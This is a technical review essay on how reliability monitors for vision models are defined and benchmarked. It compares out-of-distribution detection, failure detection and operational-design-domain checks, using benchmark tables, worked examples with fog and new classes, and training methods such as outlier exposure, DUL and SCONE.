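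The OMS monitor groups the internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, draws a box around each group, and flags values that fall outside the boxes. It uses only correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues advise. In their tests, leaving misread training images out of a similar monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%.

### Where fog belongs

The category of a foggy landing image depends on the ODD and the training data as well as on the weather.

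| Does the ODD allow fog? | Does the training set include fog? | Category of a foggy image | Monitor meant to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | ODD violation | ODD: weather and other operating data |
| Yes | No | OOD input inside the ODD | OOD: the image itself |
| Yes | Yes | In-distribution, and a threat only if the model is wrong | OMS: internal values or output |

Dario and colleagues' ODD excludes fog, so their foggy test images belong in the first row. But the dataset contains no weather information, so their ODD monitor can't detect fog, and they test the images as if they belonged in the second row.

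Whether rejecting a correct output is a mistake depends on the operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues count every correct output rejected in fog as a loss of availability. But if the ODD excludes fog, the specification requires rejecting every foggy image. In that case, the large loss they report for fog matters only if the designers want to extend the ODD.

### What the monitors caught

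The next table adds the ODD monitor, and all three monitors together, to the earlier results for unaltered images. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of flagged images that the model got wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
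| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The model was wrong on 20.2% of these images, so random flagging would give 20% in the last column. The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat that, while the OMS monitor did clearly better. Together the three caught nearly half the errors but also discarded 39% of the correct outputs.

Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because the share of errors they catch together is close to the sum of what each catches alone. But monitors that flagged images at random would also catch mostly different errors. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

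The next table makes the same comparison for altered images.

| Alteration | Model wrong | Errors among images flagged by OOD monitor | Errors among images flagged by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 22% | 40% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 25% | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 30% | 47% |
| Medium noise | 60.0% | 60% | 20% |

The results in fog support the argument for flagging only what the model gets wrong. The OOD monitor was no better than chance at choosing which images to flag. The OMS monitor chose better, though it caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the errors.

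Such a monitor can fail badly, as the noise row shows. At that level of noise, it flagged 37% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. This is likely because it examines the internal values belonging to each detected box, so it has nothing to examine if noise makes the model miss the runway altogether.

### What counts as an error in a crowded frame

Each landing image contains one runway, but a street scene may contain dozens of objects. Dario and colleagues count the whole image as wrong if the model misses an object or adds a false box. Suppose a car's model has a 95% chance of finding each pedestrian, independently of the others. It would find all the pedestrians in only about 60% of frames with ten. On a busy street, most frames would count as errors, and a monitor could score well just by counting people.

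Other researchers use narrower rules. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls an image unsafe if the detector misses any person, and ignores all other classes. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looks for missed road users in lidar data, but only within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares an object detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and flags images where the two diverge. On ordinary photographs, its AUROC for predicting missed people was 92.9%, while three OOD detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only their monitor was trained on examples of misses. Still, it shows that many ordinary misses have little to do with novelty.

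Bad weather was harder. The object detector found 66.1% of the people in all images with rain, snow or fog, and 71.4% of those in the images the monitor accepted, so it still missed more than a quarter of the people in the accepted images.

Yatbaz and colleagues found that the detector's highest confidence score was worse than guessing at identifying frames with errors, with an AUROC of 43.6%. They suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score. A missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no score. Their monitor, which follows the detector's internal values over four frames, reached 70.4%. To catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without errors, so it would have flagged nearly four in five test frames.

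Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that one label for a whole image may be too coarse, and suggest predicting how many people the detector has missed or where they are. That would help a planner slow down for one side of the road. It still wouldn't identify which misses are dangerous, because that depends on what the car is about to do.

### Estimating errors without the answer

The correct output y is unknown on the road, so a detector meant to flag the model's errors still has to estimate whether the model is wrong. Guérin and colleagues present model scope as a way to evaluate detectors, and the detectors are often the same ones that OOD researchers use.

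According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), methods designed to detect shifts also react to harmless ones, which causes many false alarms. Testing detectors against the model's actual errors would expose this weakness and could change which detector an engineer chooses.

Confidence scores avoid some of those alarms, but they become less reliable as conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. The tests used artificial shifts and cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the classifiers became less reliable at choosing the easy images to accept. The paper recommends ranking the images better or adding a separate safeguard that detects shifts. An engineer who wants to flag only errors may therefore still need to detect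 changed conditions, at least to warn that the confidence score has stopped working.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores with separate thresholds. One estimates whether the input is in-distribution and the other whether the predicted label is right, and the system accepts only inputs that pass both. Adding the first score helped considerably with images very unlike the training set but little with new classes that looked similar to it. The paper's F1 measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so two scores can never do worse than one on that measure. A car's developers would have to set both thresholds in advance.

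### Correct guesses on unreadable images

In the earlier dense-fog example, 200 images contain the same grey patch, and in one of them a pedestrian stands behind it. A model that always outputs "road" would be right on the other 199. Failure detection labels those 199 "accept" and the remaining one "flag", but no detector could tell them apart, because the pixels are the same. The oracle Ω can't either, since no function of the image can return "road" for one grey patch and "pedestrian" for an identical one.

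Guérin and colleagues ask whether an extremely bright picture of a dog is "still a dog". They use the question to argue against OOD labels, but it applies to failure labels too, because someone has to decide what the picture shows before judging whether the model got it wrong.

One reply is to flag inputs on which the chance of an error is too high, whether or not the particular output is right:

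flag x if P(f(x) is wrong | x) > limit

All 200 grey patches then have the same 0.5% chance of error, so a limit of 0.1% flags them all and a limit of 1% accepts them all. This fits Dario and colleagues' looser description of model scope as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate". But a single test image shows only whether one output was right, so engineers would have to estimate the probability from many similar images and decide which images are similar enough to count.

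Another reply is to check how the model reached its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines an out-of-model-scope input as one for which the model's internal values lack the features its predictions are known to rely on. Under that definition, a monitor would discard a correct runway position if the model had produced it without detecting those features. Anthony and colleagues give a similar reason for flagging a correct diagnosis when an artefact has hidden the evidence for it.

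## How the labelling rule changes benchmark scores

The three positions label the same test images differently, and the labels determine whether a flag counts as a success or a false alarm. An invented test shows how much this can change a detector's score. The test contains 1,000 clear images of known classes, of which the model gets 950 right; 1,000 foggy images of known classes, of which it gets 600 right; and 500 images of new classes, all of which it must get wrong. The detector flags 1,000 of these 2,500 images.

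| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, model right | 950 | 30 |
| Clear, model wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Foggy, model right | 600 | 120 |
| Foggy, model wrong | 400 | 380 |
| New class | 500 | 450 |

Recall is the share of images deserving a flag that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining images that it flags.

| What deserves a flag | Recall | False-alarm rate |
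|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 450 / 500 = 90% | 550 / 2,000 = 27.5% |
| Any shift | 950 / 1,500 = 63.3% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Any error | 850 / 950 = 89.5% | 150 / 1,550 = 9.7% |

Most of the difference in scores comes from the foggy images. The detector flags 380 foggy images that the model misclassifies. These count as false alarms if only new classes should be flagged, and as successes under the other two rules. The detector also accepts 480 foggy images that the model classifies correctly. These count as misses if any shift should be flagged, and as correct decisions under the other two rules.

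The rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival detector is unaffected by fog and flags the same 450 new-class images, plus 5% of the known-class images whether or not the model got them right (48 clear and right, 2 clear and wrong, 30 foggy and right, 20 foggy and wrong). On a benchmark that counts only new classes, the rival is clearly better, with the same recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Under failure detection, its recall is 49.7%, because it misses 478 wrong outputs while the fog-sensitive detector misses 100.

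### Building a test of new classes alone

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted to find out what real detectors respond to, so they needed images that differ from the training set in class and little else. Earlier test sets often lacked such images. One had a new class called "pastry dough", although "dough" is already a class in ImageNet-1K, the usual training set of 1,000 classes. Another had a class called "basin", whose pictures look the same as those in the training class "lakeside". Others came from narrow sources, such as close-ups of textures, so a detector could succeed by responding to the style.

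ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so both went through the same collection process. It excludes the 1,000 training classes and every class above or below them in WordNet's tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. It also excludes everything under "organism", because the tree doesn't place cattle under "herbivore". Ambiguous cases, such as a cat when the training classes are dogs and vehicles, are left out too. These exclusions were meant to leave only classes that are plainly new.

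Comparing the remaining 5,074 candidates with every training class would have taken over five million comparisons. The researchers therefore compared each training class only with classes that share its direct parent, as "oven" and "microwave" do. This gave them 13,831 pairs. They rejected classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as "viola" and "violin". After 20 hours of selection and a 6-hour review, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

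Removing the organism branch makes the test cleaner but less useful for studying roads. The test has no new classes of animal, so it doesn't directly cover the animal frame.

The ID images can be mislabelled too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) identifies 655 pictures in the ImageNet-1K validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. Benchmarks use that set as their ID images, so a detector that correctly flags one of these pictures is scored as raising a false alarm. These pictures make up 1.3% of the set, enough to obscure a difference of a point or so between good detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports the opposite mistake in a traditional test suite, where one picture labelled far-OOD is a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image.

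### The ostrich and the untrained network

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky use one photograph of an ostrich to show how detectors react to a change of appearance. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with about 100% confidence, and MSP and three newer scores all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the label stayed correct and the confidence was still 98%, but the newer scores changed sharply.

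| Score | How it works | New-class images ranked as less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest softmax probability | 95.3% |
| Energy | combines all the raw class numbers | 83.7% |
| ViM | adds a measure of unusual internal features | 61.6% |
| ReAct | caps unusually high internal values | 61.4% |

The ostrich is only one example, but they also ran a larger comparison. They used a separate network, trained on other photographs, to measure how far each test picture lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. They then split ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions of known classes) and ImageNet-OOD (new classes) into 100 groups each by this distance. At similar distances, the newer scores separated renditions from ordinary photographs more easily than they did new classes. For Energy, the fitted lines start at an AUROC of about 86% for renditions and 77% for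 new classes. For MSP, the two starting points were too close to tell apart.

This suggests that the newer scores respond more to style than to class. That conclusion depends on how the separate network measures distance, though, and another network might place a cartoon dog further from a photograph.

The next test used five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should score an AUROC of about 50% on any images. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag badly blurred photographs. They also tended to rank renditions as familiar and badly noisy photographs as more familiar than clean ones.

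Even random weights pass on some information about contrast and fine detail, which the scores probably reflect. The test shows that part of a score can come from the look of the image rather than from what the model has learned. It doesn't show how a working detector will respond to blur, because training may weaken or reverse the effect. The test is also good evidence for ImageNet-OOD, because the untrained networks couldn't distinguish its pictures from ordinary ones.

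### One set of scores, two sets of labels

The main experiment applied nine detectors to 13 convolutional networks and scored the results under both new-class detection and failure detection. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the nine, with ImageNet-OOD as the new classes. The known-class images are damaged photographs from ImageNet-C, renditions from ImageNet-R, or ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures. Max-Logit is the network's largest output before softmax, and KNN measures the distance to similar training images. In each cell, the first figure is for new-class detection and the second is for failure detection.

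| Score | Damaged photographs | Renditions | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 / 80.8 | 48.0 / 76.1 | 79.8 / 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 52.3 / 76.9 | 40.4 / 68.9 | 80.5 / 84.1 |
| Energy | 51.5 / 75.5 | 38.9 / 66.4 | 79.9 / 83.1 |
| ViM | 46.4 / 70.7 | 35.9 / 67.1 | 79.8 / 82.5 |
| KNN | 39.7 / 51.9 | 36.9 / 52.7 | 59.3 / 55.0 |

On damaged photographs, MSP does barely better than guessing under the new-class detection rule and reasonably well under the failure detection rule, even though the images, networks and scores are the same. The difference comes from the photographs that the networks misclassify. MSP tends to give these high suspicion scores, which new-class detection counts as mistakes and failure detection counts as successes.

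Under failure detection, MSP scores highest in every column. Under new-class detection with ordinary photographs, three of the nine detectors beat it, but by less than a point. Some of the larger gains in earlier papers seem to come from the choice of OOD images. ASH-B, which simplifies the internal values, beat MSP by 5.5 points when the new classes came from OpenImage-O, which draws on a different photo collection, but lost to it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which the two detectors disagreed most, ASH-B tended to flag those that look like text, which may explain the difference.

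A detector with an AUROC of 80.8% can still reject many images that the model classifies correctly. In an appendix, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many such images it would discard.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
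| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The model got all of these pictures right, so both new-class detection and failure detection would count the flags as mistakes. Someone who thinks any shift deserves a flag would still count the flags on damaged photographs and renditions as successes. New-class detection and failure detection disagree only about outputs that are wrong, and a good part of current detectors' faults involves outputs that are correct.

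### The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, applies the new-class rule to a much larger mixture. Its standard test for ImageNet-1K uses 45,000 ordinary validation pictures as ID images. The near-OOD side has 49,000 pictures from SSB-hard, which covers 980 other ImageNet-21K classes, and 5,879 from NINCO, which its makers checked by hand. The full-spectrum test keeps the OOD side unchanged and adds three sets to the ID side:

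| Added ID images | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10,000 | 15 kinds of damage at 5 strengths |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | newer photographs, gathered in a similar way |

In a full-spectrum score, artistic renditions have three times the weight of all the damaged photographs together. Fog is one of the 15 kinds of damage, so it accounts for about 670 of the 95,000 in-distribution images. The score can show a general sensitivity to appearance, but it gives little information about fog.

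With the ResNet-50, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test, and its far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.23% to 72.32%. Most other detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues take the drop to mean that detectors are likely to flag known classes whose appearance has changed, and they regard this as a defect.

The classifier's accuracy on the images labelled ID also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%. Since the ordinary images are the same in both tests, its accuracy on the 50,000 added images must have been about 35%. A detector with a perfect score on the benchmark would accept all 95,000 ID images, including about 43,400 that the classifier got wrong. About 32,600 of those come from the three added sets.

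So part of MSP's drop comes from flagging images that the classifier got wrong. The published figures don't separate the scores of correctly and wrongly classified images, so we can't tell from them how large that part is. The ImageNet-OOD results show that MSP also discards many shifted images that the classifier labels correctly, so the figures don't vindicate MSP.

Better classifiers reduce the conflict. AugMix, which trains the network on blended alterations of each picture, raised accuracy on the full-spectrum ID images to 57.46% and MSP's near-OOD AUROC to 63.14%. With SHE, a score that compares the network's internal values with stored patterns for each class, the AUROC rose from 61.21% to 69.66%. That gain is large for a three-point rise in accuracy, so AugMix probably also makes the features depend less on style. But even with AugMix, the network misclassifies more than two in five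 of the images that the detector should accept.

### A definition that points the other way

The labels in the full-spectrum test fit poorly with the formal definition of OOD in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region R of images and labels such that

P_OOD(R) > δ and P_ID(R) < ε for every ε > 0

The second condition amounts to P_ID(R) = 0, meaning that nearly everything the OOD distribution produces must fall in a region R where the reference distribution produces nothing. The paper's example is a car picture with the label "car", which never occurs in a dataset of animals.

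If the training photographs are the reference, the definition makes a pencil sketch labelled "dog" OOD because no such sketch occurs among them, even though its label is on the list. Fog so dense that no training image resembles it is also OOD. ImageNet-V2 would probably count as ID, because its photographs overlap heavily with the originals.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless say that shifted images remain in-distribution because their classes are known. One could reconcile the two statements by using a wider reference distribution that includes dogs in every style and every kind of weather. But then "in-distribution" no longer means "like the training data", and someone has to decide how far the wider distribution extends. They also say that the definition agrees with a description of OOD data as samples "to which the model cannot generalize". Under that description, many shifted images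 would be OOD for a classifier that gets about 35% of them right.

Counting every known class as ID is a decision about what the detector should do, and the density definition doesn't supply it.

### Full-spectrum scores in 2026

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports full-spectrum results for about twenty detectors, with separate figures for SSB-hard and NINCO. The average of these two figures is a near-OOD score comparable with the standard score from Zhang and colleagues. All figures are AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. RMDS is a variant of the MDS distance, and GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would respond to an image.

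| Score | Standard | Full-spectrum | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 59.9% | 17.5 |
| RMDS | 77.0% | 62.1% | 14.9 |
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 19.3 |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 12.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 10.3 |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 19.6 |
| KNN | 71.1% | 51.8% | 19.3 |

Of the 19 detectors that appear in both papers, GradNorm ranks 13th on the standard test and first on the full-spectrum test. Across all 19, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much of that agreement comes from the same three detectors taking the last three places on both tests.

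Newer detectors have not removed the problem. The 2026 paper's method replaces each image's internal values with an average set taken from ID images, keeping only the order of the original values. Its average AUROC over five OOD sets is 86.6% in the standard test but 70.3% in the full-spectrum test. The older method ASH has the best full-spectrum average in the table, at 76.3%.

How easily detectors can detect each shift helps to explain the drops. Gabetni and colleagues report that most unsupervised detectors had an AUROC of only 54% to 59% for telling ImageNet-V2 from the original photographs, but about 74% to 76% for ImageNet-C. Adding ImageNet-V2 to the ID side should therefore lower a detector's score only slightly, while adding ImageNet-C should lower it more, because detectors tend to flag the damaged photographs that now count as ID.

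Other recent papers use the same pictures with the opposite label. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts ImageNet-R, sketches and ImageNet-A as OOD in one of its tests, and Karmacharya and colleagues do the same with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Flagging a painting of a known class raises a detector's score in these papers but lowers it in a full-spectrum table. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls shifted pictures of known classes "closed-set OOD" in one test and covariate-shifted ID in another. A reader who sees "AUROC on ImageNet-R" in an abstract needs the paper's labelling rule to know whether flagging those pictures counts as correct.

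### ImageNet-FS-X: the same shifts on both sides

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, the ID images include cartoons and damaged photographs, but the OOD sets have no matching cartoons or damage. Style is therefore a misleading cue, because the strangest-looking images are often ones the detector should accept. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) removed this imbalance.

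ImageNet-X divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 new ones. It splits classes that share a parent in the class hierarchy, so "dalmatian" is known and "Great Pyrenees", another breed of dog, is new. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same division to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. A cartoon dalmatian is in-distribution and a cartoon Great Pyrenees is out-of-distribution, so detecting that a picture is a cartoon no longer helps or hurts much.

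The table shows the AUROC for five of the nine detectors tested that are based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. MCM is essentially MSP applied to CLIP, while the others add local image features, extra text labels, or training on a few images per class.

| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.3% | 68.8% | 5.5 |
| GL-MCM | 75.4% | 70.8% | 4.6 |
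| NegLabel | 72.2% | 68.5% | 3.7 |
| CLIPN-A | 77.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 |
| NegPrompt | 81.0% | 75.1% | 5.8 |

All nine detectors lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points, far less than the 15 that MSP lost in OpenOOD. The balanced design probably explains some of the difference, but CLIP is also more robust to unusual styles than a ResNet-50. Nobody has tested both kinds of model on both benchmarks in a way that would separate these causes.

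The order of the detectors barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Noda and colleagues conclude that adding covariate shift doesn't alter the ranking much if the semantic shift stays the same. That may hold for balanced tests of CLIP detectors, but the OpenOOD figures show that it isn't true in general. They also argue that training on a few images makes detectors more sensitive to style, but the evidence is weak. Detectors trained this way dropped by an average of 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the others, and the largest drop was for CLIPN-A, which has no such training.

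The other benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, comes closer to a change of camera. One half uses wildlife-camera photographs, in which new species are OOD and known species at new camera locations are covariate-shifted ID. CLIP without extra training classified only 7.6% of the known animals correctly at the familiar locations and 14.7% at the new ones, even though the detectors' AUROC scores looked decent (78.7% for NegLabel, the best, and 76.4% for MCM). Under the benchmark's rule, a perfect detector would accept about 18,300 pictures of known species, and CLIP would misclassify roughly 87% of them.

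In the other half, which uses satellite images from different years, no detector exceeded 56.5%. These figures are more useful than most because the paper reports accuracy as well as AUROC. It gives no accuracy for ImageNet-FS-X, so a reader can't work out how many wrong outputs a detector is supposed to accept on that benchmark.

### Reporting enough to recover all three scores

For a detector with a fixed threshold, the table at the start of the worked example is enough. It only has to give the size of each of the five groups and the number of flags in each, and readers can then add up the groups under whichever labelling rule they prefer.

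AUROC needs slightly more, because it compares pairs of images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky split the new-class AUROC into two parts. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the known classes, and A(g, h) is the chance that a random image from group h looks more suspicious than one from group g, then

new-class AUROC = a × A(right, new) + (1 − a) × A(wrong, new)

This explains why, on ordinary photographs, Max-Logit beat MSP by 0.7 points under new-class detection but lost to it by 2.8 points under failure detection.

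| Score | A(right, new) | A(wrong, new) | A(right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Max-Logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

Max-Logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating correct outputs from new classes. Its gain under the new-class rule came entirely from ranking misread known images as more familiar, whereas a safety engineer would want them ranked as less familiar. Those three columns are enough to recover all six published scores to within 0.3 points, assuming the networks were right on about 77% of the 50,000 validation images. The formula then gives new-class AUROCs of 79.5%, 80.7% and 80.1%. Weighting the first and third columns by the number of new and misread images gives failure-detection AUROCs of 86.8%, 84.0% and 83.0%.

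A test with changed conditions has five groups and therefore ten pairs. Any of the three AUROCs is a weighted average of some of these pairs:

AUROC = sum of (share of g among images to accept) × (share of h among images to flag) × A(g, h)

The sum runs over every group g that the rule accepts and every group h that it flags. Under a rule that flags every shift, a detector should rank a foggy image that the model reads correctly as more suspicious than a clear one that the model misreads. A rule that flags only errors reverses that order, so a detector that gains on this pair under one rule loses exactly as much under the other.

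Neither OpenOOD's published near-OOD score and accuracy nor a table for ImageNet-FS-X provides the ten values. Li and colleagues' joint measure captures failure detection in a single figure, counting an error whenever the model accepts an image from a new class or one it has misclassified, but they didn't test it on covariate-shifted images.

FPR95 can't be recovered from the pairs because it depends on a threshold. Researchers should also report how they chose that threshold. In one experiment, Li and colleagues set two thresholds on CIFAR-100 photographs with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, then tested them with handwritten digits as the new classes. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 when they chose the best pair of thresholds on the test images.

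The easiest solution is to publish one row per image, with the suspicion score, the model's output, the correct label, whether the class is new, and the kind and strength of any change in conditions. For OpenOOD's near-OOD test, that would be about 150,000 rows. An engineer could then weight fog by how common it is in a particular town, rather than by its 0.7% share of the benchmark's ID side. Handling the glare frame would require one more column, where people record whether the labelled object is still visible.

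## Whether one system can handle weather and still flag unknown objects

A car's perception system should keep recognising a pedestrian in fog and also flag a dog if it wasn't trained to recognise dogs. Recognising the pedestrian requires an output that stays the same when weather changes the image, while flagging the dog requires an output that reacts to new objects. If engineers use one signal for both, usually the model's confidence, training that improves one ability may damage the other.

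Handling weather and flagging unknown objects don't always conflict. In OpenOOD's tests, AugMix training made a ResNet-50 more accurate on changed images and better at detecting new classes. The conflict appears mainly when training directly targets unknown objects.

### Teaching a model to be unsure

A popular method called outlier exposure adds training images that belong to none of the model's classes. For ordinary images, training rewards the correct label. For the outliers, it rewards giving every class the same probability. With y for the correct label, u for the even spread and α for the weight on the outliers, training minimises

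cross-entropy(f(x), y) on known images + α × cross-entropy(f(x′), u) on outliers

A three-class model should then give a dog about 0.33 for each class, and the low MSP will flag it. But a pedestrian in fog also differs from the training images, so the model may learn to spread its probability across the classes for that pedestrian too. If the probability of "pedestrian" drops from 0.82 to 0.40, it may still be the highest, but with a slightly larger drop, another class can exceed it and change the label.

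*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. The shifted test images came from two other photo collections with the same classes and from the damaged photographs in CIFAR-10-C. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10% and also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training.

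Each training step used 256 outliers for every 128 known images, a fairly high ratio, so a lower one might do less harm.

### A lower limit on the error

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, offer a mathematical reason for the damage. They derive a lower limit on a model's error for known classes in changed conditions:

error ≥ C − √2 × √(L − log K) − 2d

K is the number of classes. L is the average outlier loss on images of new classes. Its minimum is log K, which it reaches when the model gives every class the same probability. C is a constant that depends on the type of model and the two sets of images, and d measures how differently models of that type can behave on the two sets.

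The invented probabilities for the animal frame were 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33. They give L = 1.27, and log 3 is 1.10, so the middle term is about 0.59. If training makes the output for such images completely uniform, that term falls to zero and the lower limit on the error rises by about 0.59.

"Error" here means cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The fog frame's error is 0.20 when the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.82, and 0.92 when the probability is 0.40, though "pedestrian" can still be the top class at 0.40. The theorem therefore concerns the model's confidence in the correct class, which can fall without the model making more mistakes.

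The term d weakens the result further. If two models can disagree strongly about foggy pedestrians while agreeing about dogs, d is large, and the limit may fall below zero and rule nothing out. Zhang, Feng and colleagues expect d to be small because some new classes closely resemble known ones. That is reasonable for a deer and a dog, but a flexible network can often treat a foggy pedestrian and a dog quite differently. The theorem gives a reason to expect the trade-off but does not prove that every model must make it.

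### How large the cost is

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also measured the trade-off. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. "Accepted" in the table is the share of images from new classes that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary known images. SCONE and DUL are two methods that try to both handle changed conditions and flag unknown objects.

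| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy with noise | CIFAR-10: new classes accepted | ImageNet-200: accuracy with noise | ImageNet-200: new classes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 87.4% | 42.0% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| Energy-based version | 79.0% | 3.6% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| SCONE | 78.8% | 7.0% | 74.9% | 52.5% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

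On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged (96.0%, against 96.1% with ordinary training), so a developer who tested only in good conditions would miss the drop. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy on noisy images, but it also improved detection much less.

The amount of outlier training matters too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied its weight for the energy-based version on CIFAR-10:

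| Weight on outliers | Error with noise | New classes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.001 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 6.1% |

The first seven points of improvement in detection cost less than one point of accuracy, while the last two cost eight. An engineer could stop early and keep most of both abilities. (Ordinary training has a lower error here than in the previous table, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

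### Separating the label from the alarm

Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) as a way to handle weather and still flag unknown objects. Their model outputs one positive number per class. Each number's share of the total gives the probability of that class, and a higher total means less uncertainty about the probabilities. The outputs 80, 10, 10 and 8, 1, 1 both give the first class a probability of 0.8, but that probability is much less certain in the second set.

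During training on outliers, DUL lowers this firmness but keeps the class probabilities close to their previous values. The detector flags images with low firmness, so the model doesn't have to flatten its class probabilities to flag an image. On CIFAR-10, DUL was as accurate on noisy images as a model with ordinary training, and it failed to flag 5.9% of new-class images.

The detection score measures how well the detector separates new classes from ordinary images, and the accuracy score measures how often the model labels noisy images correctly, but neither measures how often the detector flags a noisy image of a known class. A car using such a system might label a pedestrian in fog correctly and still flag the image as unknown. A test of full-spectrum detection needs to measure how often this happens, preferably for fog and glare as well as noise.

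### Learning from unlabelled images

SCONE, introduced a year earlier in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), relies on images that a deployed model receives anyway. It combines labelled training images with an unlabelled, unsorted mixture of ordinary images, known classes in changed conditions, and new classes.

The method uses the energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw number. The invented raw numbers for the three-class model give an energy of −5.0 for the clear pedestrian, −3.2 for the foggy one and −2.1 for the dog. The detector flags anything above 0, so training has to raise the dog's energy above 0 and keep both pedestrians' energies below it.

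An earlier method, WOODS, pushes the energy of as many unlabelled images above 0 as it can while keeping that of labelled images below 0. The energy of foggy pedestrians in the unlabelled mixture then rises along with that of the dogs, and the model begins to misclassify the pedestrians as their raw scores shrink. SCONE adds a margin by requiring labelled images to have an energy below some negative value, such as −5, which also lowers the energy of unlabelled images that resemble them.

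Bai and colleagues tested WOODS and SCONE on handwritten digits, with a mixture of 40% clothing images, 30% damaged digits and 30% ordinary digits. Accuracy on the damaged digits was 88.1% with WOODS and 96.5% with SCONE. On shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, it was 52.8% with WOODS and 84.7% with SCONE.

The theory assumes that the network's internal values for every shifted image are close to those for a training image of the same class. This may be true of images with moderate fog, but it almost certainly isn't true of the glare frame, because most of the pedestrian is missing from it.

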